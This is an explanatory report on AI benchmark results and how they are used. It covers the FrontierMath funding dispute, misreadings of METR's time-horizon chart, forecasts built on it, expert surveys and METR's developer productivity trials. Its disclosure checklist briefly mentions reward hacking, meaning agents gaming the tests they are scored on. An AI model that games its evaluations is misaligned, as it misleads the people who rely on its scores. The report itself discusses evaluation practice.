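The best-known dispute over who pays for a benchmark involves Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

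In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from announcing it earlier. In his reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he wrote that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

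Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract required OpenAI's consent before Epoch named it publicly, but did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch accepted that it should have told them more systematically.

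Besiroglu had also mentioned a set of problems "unseen" by OpenAI. According to the clarification, Epoch was still finalising these 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive them without the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on that set, The Decoder reported.

Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The damage came from outsiders having to rely on a verbal promise and rivals not having the same access. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also contacted the existing contributors individually.

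### What a published score should come with

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they can, so that others can judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. The exceptions, in AISI's summary, are details that could help someone cause harm or contaminate the test, such as questions about biological weapons. For an agent benchmark, readers need at least:

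- the exact model, its effort setting and whether its safeguards were on;
- the version of the benchmark and the number of tasks in the run;
- the scaffold, its tools, and the limits on tokens, time and memory;
- the number of agents and attempts per task, and the rule for counting a success;
- the confidence interval;
- the treatment of refusals, crashes and reward hacking;
- the source and settings of every rival's score;
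- the names of those who paid for the benchmark, had access to the answers or could block publication;
- any other benchmarks that the publisher ran but left out.

Readers can't check for omitted benchmarks themselves unless the publisher names its tests before running them.

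## What the press, investors and the public take from the results

METR's time horizon chart has probably reached more people outside the AI field than any other agent benchmark result. People who shared it often left out that the agents succeed only half the time on tasks of the stated length, and that most of the tasks are software work.

### How the chart spread

METR released the chart on 19 March 2025 with a paper, a blog post and posts on Twitter. In the blog post, Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years, agents would independently complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. They also wrote that the best agents at the time could not carry out substantial projects alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, but could "only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long".

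Further down, the post left out the word "software" and described AI systems that could carry out "month-long projects" if the trend lasted until the end of the decade. The paper's title also left out software until the conference version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The forecast also differed between two versions of the announcement. The forum copy, *METR* (West, 2025), gave "under a decade", while the other version gave under five years.

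Claims grew larger on social media. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted a post predicting that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. METR had not tested such tasks, since even its messier ones were fairly clean. By then the chart had also appeared in the Financial Times.

Marcus and Davis praised the paper but accused METR's blog and tweets of dropping its careful qualifications. The accusation is about half right for the blog. Its summary specifies software and its introduction openly describes what agents couldn't do, but its boldest forecasts, which people were most likely to repeat, omit the restriction to software.

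In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. In an article on 5 February, MIT Technology Review called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR praised the article as "particularly nuanced" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). On 6 February, METR opened a web page for its latest horizons, where it now answers the common misreadings one by one.

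The corrections had mixed success. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report on a British radio station's website, appeared later that month. It explained that a model fails half the time on tasks of its stated length, and quoted METR's Joel Becker saying that he and his colleagues were "increasingly nervous" about their measurements. But it also said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, when the doubling is in the length of tasks that models complete half the time. For a model with GPT-5's slope, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to about 64%.

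In March, Thompson (2026) warned in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a measure loses precision when it becomes a meme. His own newsletter illustrates the problem by repeating an outdated figure. METR had announced in February that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours, but it had corrected the figure to about 12 hours two weeks before he published.

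The New York Times profiled METR in April, in the article that The Star reprinted. The reporter cited MIT Technology Review's verdict, mentioned Witkin's critique and explained that the tasks cover only programming and AI research. But the reporter also described the doubling as applying to tasks that an agent could complete "reliably", and never mentioned the 50% success rate. METR's launch post had used "reliably" for tasks that take a few minutes, not an hour. The mistake is easy to make because METR's own announcement used the phrase "50% reliability", which becomes a claim about dependable work if the number is left out.

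In November, MIT Technology Review covered METR's new tasks and asked how far progress on checkable work carries over to work that requires judgement. This time, retellings of the article kept the main limitation, which was AI's weakness on judgement. Newsroom America put it in its headline, even though it was summarising two of its own short items about the article, and Faisal (2026) did the same in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

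Both summaries were less accurate on the numbers, wrongly giving the original chart's doubling time as four months. Faisal took the work-week figure from a report in The Information, but the longest horizon Kinniment and colleagues found for public models was 27 hours, about two-thirds of a 40-hour week, and only at 50% success. By contrast, the claim in his article's summary line that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work understates the models' ability. METR had rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations.

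### Sequoia's hundred-year tasks

The Silicon Valley investment firm Sequoia Capital declared in *2026*, a January 2026 essay for company founders, that artificial general intelligence had arrived in the form of agents that can work for long periods. The essay cited METR's seven-month doubling time and called the performance of such agents the one exponential curve to bet on. Extrapolating from that trend, it projected that agents would "work reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take a human expert a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century.

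Sequoia Capital did not give a starting point for this calculation, but elsewhere in the essay it estimated that agents could already work reliably for about 30 minutes. That figure is close to the 80% horizons of the time, and starting from it roughly reproduces the firm's dates, so "reliably" probably means with an 80% success rate.

Other starting points and doubling times from METR's work give very different dates. The table counts a working century as 200,000 hours:

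| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date of a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes in January 2026 | 7 months | Late 2036 |
| 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, 50% success) | 7 months | Late 2034 |
| 27 hours in November 2026 (50% success) | 3.6 months | Autumn 2030 |

Forecasts also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated when models would reach a 125-year horizon. His 95% interval ran from June 2031 to October 2033 assuming steady exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 assuming an accelerating curve that fit the data equally well.

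By these standards, Sequoia's dates are cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the one-day mark at 50% success a month after the essay came out. But it is unclear what a century-long task would be. A century of work is more than 6,000 times as long as the longest task in METR's suite at the time. The longest extrapolation Kwa still defends is to tasks of one working month in 2030, and a century is about ten doublings beyond that.

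Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most human projects that last for months require people to work together. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR's tasks can't show which, because none of them involves interacting with a person.

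Some of Sequoia's examples, such as going through every customer support ticket ever filed and cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials, aren't long tasks by METR's definition. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them at once. The same applies to the support tickets and to much of the work on the trials. An agent with a short horizon could do such work today if a company ran enough copies of it, so these examples don't depend on the curve. Another example, rewriting the US tax code to make it coherent, fits the definition better because each change affects the others.

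The essay also switches between two measures of time. Its forecast correctly refers to how long a task takes human experts, but its main example gives the agent's own working time, 31 minutes to find a job candidate. A recruiter might need a day for the same search. METR's tasks also don't include recruiting.

### What a five-hour horizon means

Confusing human time with the agent's time is one of the mistakes that METR's staff correct most often. Claude Opus 4.5, with a published horizon of nearly five hours, is a convenient example for this and other common readings:

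| Common reading | What METR's results support |
|---|---|
| It works alone for five hours. | It has about a 50% chance on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes much sooner. |
| It can do any five-hour job. | The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they require little background. |
| It can do half of all jobs. | The 50% is a success rate on METR's tasks. It is not a share of occupations. |
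| It is reliable at that length. | It fails about as often as it succeeds. |

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents take fewer actions, often write a program in one go, and look things up less. A manager therefore can't use the time horizon to determine how long to leave an agent running. An agent can also run for many hours without achieving anything.

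Time horizons vary by type of task, so a model with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily do every five-hour job. Kwa estimates in his note for METR that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks, a reduction that would cut Opus 4.5's five hours to between three and seven minutes.

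Even within programming, longer tasks are not always harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, the set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes, and Kwa doesn't know why it made no difference.

Reading a 50% success rate on tasks as "half of all jobs" confuses tasks with occupations. Suppose a job consisted only of ten five-hour programming tasks each fortnight. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing each task and its failures were independent, it would complete all ten about once in a thousand fortnights. In practice, some tasks are easy for a given agent and others are beyond it, so it would probably do the same part of the job well every time and need help with the rest.

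Kwa thinks some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. He also warns that doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the work people can hand over to it. An agent that needs help half as often will probably get stuck in more complicated ways, so helping it will take longer each time.

### What the critics get wrong

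Sceptics have misread the chart too. Marcus and Davis called it absurd to suppose that o3 could do everything a person can do in 1.7 hours. METR had not claimed this, although some enthusiasts came close. Marcus and Davis also asked where songwriting belongs on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah". This variation is a good reason not to extend the chart to songwriting, but it doesn't affect a measurement of programming.

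Their better argument is that the choice of tasks determines the time horizon. They suspected that one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds, and another a horizon of 20 minutes. METR's own results for visual tasks support the general point. But the two critics went too far in concluding that the chart can't support predictions at all. Across METR's suite, the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well, and most changes to the analysis leave the doubling time roughly the same.

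When METR added Claude Mythos to its graph in May 2026, some Twitter users panicked. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph, and another user joked about horizons of 580 times the age of the universe. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a baby who doubles in weight in its first four months doesn't go on doubling until college. The comparison is a fair warning about open-ended extrapolation, but it doesn't show when the horizons will stop doubling.

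Marcus also objected that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, and thought models still had plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95%. He is right that a model that passes half of the hardest tasks can still fail many others. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but this only partly solves the problem because it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% one. His guess that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index was better supported. METR's chart didn't imply success at freelance design work, and the best agent in the index's July results, Claude Fable 5, scored 16.1%.

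The recent rise looks far more dramatic when the vertical axis uses an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours were plotted ten centimetres high on an ordinary scale, GPT-5 would be at three centimetres and the first GPT-4 at half a millimetre. One reader who commented on Marcus's article believed the opposite, that a logarithmic scale makes steady progress look exponential and an ordinary scale would show only incremental gains.

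Headlines can also obscure a critic's argument. Naam called the most important charts in AI "wrong", but he was mainly comparing companies' internal data with other people's extrapolations of METR's results and with a forecast scenario. He acknowledged that METR's chart measures benchmark performance. Sceptics who distrusted the chart were quick to cite a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, even though METR ran that trial too.

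### Attention, money and changed minds

There is plenty of evidence that METR's evaluations attracted attention. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told the New York Times that they had been "hugely influential" and had reached audiences far beyond Silicon Valley. There is much less evidence that they influenced investors. The profile in The Star suggests that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market, and links the chart to hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips. Coast FM likewise described markets as reacting to small changes in AI assessments.

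Neither article identifies a share price that moved after a METR result or a company that changed its plans because of one. AI companies also have other reasons to buy chips, such as customer demand. The Sequoia essay shows that a prominent investor used the chart to persuade founders, but the firm may well have believed in agents already. A better test would compare share prices just after METR's announcements with those on ordinary days. METR often publishes a horizon some time after a model's release, which would help researchers separate the effect of the measurement from that of the model.

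The people who most clearly changed their minds work at METR. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in March that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Becker told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension since he understood the trend in AI. Both know the data unusually well, so their reactions are a poor guide to what a newspaper reader would conclude.

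For the general public, the most relevant experiment is by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults and randomly assigned them to four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth received no date. Everyone then estimated when automation would take over their own and other people's jobs, and rated their worry about job loss and their support for various policies.

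The dates had little effect. People who read about AI's rapid development thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but their support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. UC Merced's account is inconsistent about worry, first reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and later that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible.

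The experiment could have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question would usually not have been statistically significant. Still, it is good evidence that merely telling people change is imminent doesn't transform their opinions.

Menon and Zhang's study is much weaker evidence about benchmarks, because they tested stated dates, a year before METR's chart existed. A chart offers data instead of an expert's word, which could make it more convincing, but readers have to work out for themselves what a longer horizon means for their jobs. To measure the chart's effect, researchers would have to show it to a random half of participants and compare the beliefs of the two groups. They could also vary the caption, to see whether people expect less of AI when they learn that "five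 hours" means an agent succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time.

Surveys by Anthropic suggest that people disagree more about where AI is going than about what it can do now. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the company asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of AI's present abilities. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

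None of the report's main findings concerns benchmarks, so they do not show whether trend charts like METR's, which track the pace of progress, contribute to this gap. The staff differ from the public in many other ways that could also explain it. They chose to work at an AI company, have a financial interest in its success and may see models before release. They also report saving more time with AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, against 26% of the public.

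Sacher and colleagues found one pattern that held in both groups: people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The survey shows only that these two beliefs go together, not that a more impressive benchmark result would make people fear unemployment. When Menon and Zhang tried to change people's expectations in an experiment, the participants' views on policy stayed almost the same.

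## How forecasters and AI experts use the results

Forecasters use time horizons to estimate when AI will reach milestones that no benchmark measures, such as being able to do all of an AI company's programming. The best-documented attempt comes from a research group called the AI Futures Project. In its scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group also published its calculations, so outsiders can see which steps rely on benchmark data and which on judgement.

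### From a trend to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but 30 times as fast. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend to the horizon such a coder would need:

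| Step | Median estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% horizon of 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Horizon needed | Lifland: 10 years of work; Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Judgement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | A compromise between trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Speed-up | 40–45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Judgement and a few data points |
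| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 4 more months | Past price falls, adjusted by judgement |
| Lead of unreleased models | 1.2 months earlier | Judgement |

Lifland's median estimate of the necessary horizon was ten working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Reaching that median from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take until spring 2031. If each took 10% less time than the last, they would be complete by spring 2028. Jurkovic's lower threshold would be reached in late 2028 on the steady trend and in August 2027 on the accelerating one. Unlike the full model, these calculations leave out the last two steps and the help that AI gives to AI research.

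In the accelerating version, the doublings shorten fast enough that an infinite number of them fit into 45 months, so the horizon passes every possible threshold by the end of 2028. The exact horizon a superhuman coder requires therefore makes little difference to a forecast that assumes this kind of growth.

Changes to the forecasting model can shift its forecasts as much as new test results can. In May 2025, after outside criticism, Lifland moved this model's median forecast from August 2027 to February 2029. About 13 of the 18 months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research.

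### The gap between test and real work

The other model starts from the date when agents match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems. It then adds the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The figures are medians, in months of progress at the pace of 2024:

| What AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
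|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The FutureSearch forecasters allowed less time than Lifland or Jurkovic for AI to handle longer tasks, the gap that METR's trend addresses most directly. Their medians for the other gaps add up to 62 months, against 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. These longer estimates explain most of the difference between their median date of 2032 and those of Lifland (2028) and Jurkovic (2027).

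The estimates for vague goals show how much forecasters can learn from benchmark data. Jurkovic found that agents lagged on METR's messier tasks by 15 months for tasks under an hour and by seven months for longer ones. He still chose a median of three months because he expected an AI that can manage very long projects to have closed much of the gap already. The FutureSearch forecasters pointed out that agents on RE-Bench checked their score at least 25 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times. An agent that depends on constant feedback may struggle where there is none. Both arguments are reasonable, and the data available in 2025 were not enough to determine which deserved more weight.

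*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the whole approach, because people have usually discovered new gaps once AI crossed the old ones. The "anything else" row is meant to cover undiscovered gaps, but it is by definition a guess. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which explains FutureSearch's view, adds that working within a fixed model makes it hard to consider every factor. All the forecasters therefore adjusted their final dates by judgement, to 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

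### Moving away from time horizons

The group replaced these models in December 2025. The new model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using it for coding. At first, the predicted date depended on METR's time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

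By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder meant a 20-fold speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or until May 2028. But the starting value was very uncertain. Kokotajlo took a 1.04-fold speed from a METR study as roughly the lowest plausible value, which moves the date to spring 2030 in the same formula. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4-fold, which moves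 it to September 2027. The speedup is hard to measure, though its meaning is clearer than that of the well-measured number the group had used before.

Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose many of the inputs themselves. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Even with a shared model, their final median dates ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

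The forecasts jumped again in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance. Their new extrapolations use staff reports of productivity, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than simply extending METR's time horizons.

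That matters because horizons alone point to a later date. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that a typical "AI 2027" path in the original model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. In November the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, and their 80% horizon must be shorter. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they were at least eight months behind that path. The true delay may be smaller, because METR's new tasks are harder than the old ones and companies have stronger models internally.

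Other forecasters revised their predictions in the same month. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several more people who reconsidered after METR's assessment, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

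### What a panel of experts expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about METR's 80% horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The table gives the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the average level of importance each group expected AI to reach by 2040.

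| Group | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more | AI's importance: mid-2025 → spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7.86 → 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7.50 → 7.89 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.18 → 7.25 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. This result already met the public's forecast for December and nearly met the other two groups' forecasts.

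The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, which is the old long-run rate. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about the same number of doublings, yet the experts allowed more than three years for it. If the seven-month rate had continued from the Mythos result, the horizon would have passed eight hours in early 2027. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, and "8 hours or more" could include much longer tasks. But many probably answered each question by intuition, without working out what their earlier answer implied.

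The importance scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, runs to 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, level 8 replaced level 7 as the most common choice. But 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer. The panel saw new products and news as well as benchmark scores in those months, so the shift can't be credited to benchmarks alone.

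### Cotra's two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's revision shows how much a single result can change an expert's forecast. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she forecast that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extending the old trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she went slightly higher because growth might have sped up.

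In March, after METR's result of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She was impressed that, of the 19 tasks rated at over eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, though only four reliably. She also argued that most month-long projects divide into shorter pieces, so an agent that can handle two weeks of work might manage projects of almost any length.

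So far, her January forecast of 24 hours has done better than her March forecast of 100. METR measured 27 hours in November, and reaching 100 would take almost two more doublings in the last weeks of the year. The comparison is not quite fair to the March forecast, which was about tasks like those in the old suite. That suite is saturated, so nobody can check the forecast properly. Still, she raised her forecast fourfold after a very uncertain result, and the trend she had started from held up well.

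Her view on the larger question of whether AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 barely changed. In January she gave it a 10% chance. Others had told her this was a bit high by the time of the March post in Planned Obsolescence, but she again considered 10% about right. Research judgement and creativity seemed to her separate obstacles.

### Have forecasters erred in one direction?

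The "AI 2027" scenario predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted 65% on OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a desktop computer. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) judged the agents to be late, while *Checking in on AI-2027* found that they reached the predicted OSWorld score in September, on an updated version of the test. The AI Futures Project graded overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August 2026 had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

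A larger test comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of 421 people who made predictions around the end of 2024:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
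| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Only the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high. Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit implied that an agent that solved only the fair problems would score at most about 84%. Forecasts of 85% and 88% therefore partly depended on agents solving faulty problems. There is little room for a forecast to be too low on a benchmark close to its ceiling, or too high on a new, hard one.

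These forecasters expected fast progress, and half thought AI would outperform people at every task by 2030. Broader groups made less accurate forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with the results. In August 2025, he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the expert panel's predictions, but the best score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it solved one in 2026. According to Todd, it was mainly the leaders of AI companies who were too optimistic, and only slightly.

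Since 2025, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters predicted, but somewhat slower than in the fastest scenario. The forecasters' misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the number of misses suggests, because many share one cause. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on most benchmarks at once. If progress slowed, people who now extrapolate the fast trend would all forecast too much progress.

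### Why the same scores lead to different dates

Epoch found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the 2025 scores about equally well. Predicting benchmark scores well is therefore weak evidence of being right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how much progress towards human-level AI a high score indicates, so more accurate benchmarks would not lead them to agree.

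A forecaster's view of this can change. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended METR's trend at 170 days per doubling, which put month-long tasks at 80% reliability four years away, and treated very short timelines as less likely. In a later Redwood post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the same forecaster admits a large error. He had expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times METR's figures, but they seemed to be about 20 times those figures. On tasks drawn at random from the work of AI companies, horizons were shorter than METR's. A forecaster who has easily checked tasks in mind will therefore choose a much earlier date than one thinking of AI companies' typical work.

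The largest disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with long timelines expect other obstacles then, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. Evidence of faster AI research can't change their minds about those obstacles. The panel's median expert expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks by 2030, but not to outperform top professionals in every desk job until 2050. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year.

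## Whether benchmark scores predict results at work

Forecasters who rely on coding uplift need to know how much faster people work with AI, which benchmark scores don't measure. METR has tried to measure this directly since 2025. Sceptics of the time horizon chart liked to cite METR's first trial.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a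 built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning, who knew the trial's design, had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers were otherwise decent judges of their own work, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

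Developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues wrote 47% more lines of code with AI for each hour the work was forecast to take. A study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. Earlier field experiments counted lines, saved changes or submissions, and found increases of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before a coin flip decided whether developers could use AI, and by measuring only how long the tasks took.

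Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, Becker and colleagues found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI;
- they knew their projects very well;
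- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI's output was unreliable;
- the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

Evidence counted against six other possible explanations, including outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. The remaining ten were unclear, including whether the developers could have used the tools more effectively.

This result concerns models that are now several generations old, and it was narrow even at the time. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might show if the effect of AI varied between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The estimates ranged from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows people down on average. The trial is good evidence about these 16 people and their projects, but it could not establish that AI slowed programmers in general.

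### The follow-up

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. (This 4% corresponds to Kokotajlo's low estimate, that developers work 1.04 times as fast with AI.) Neither interval rules out that AI made no difference.

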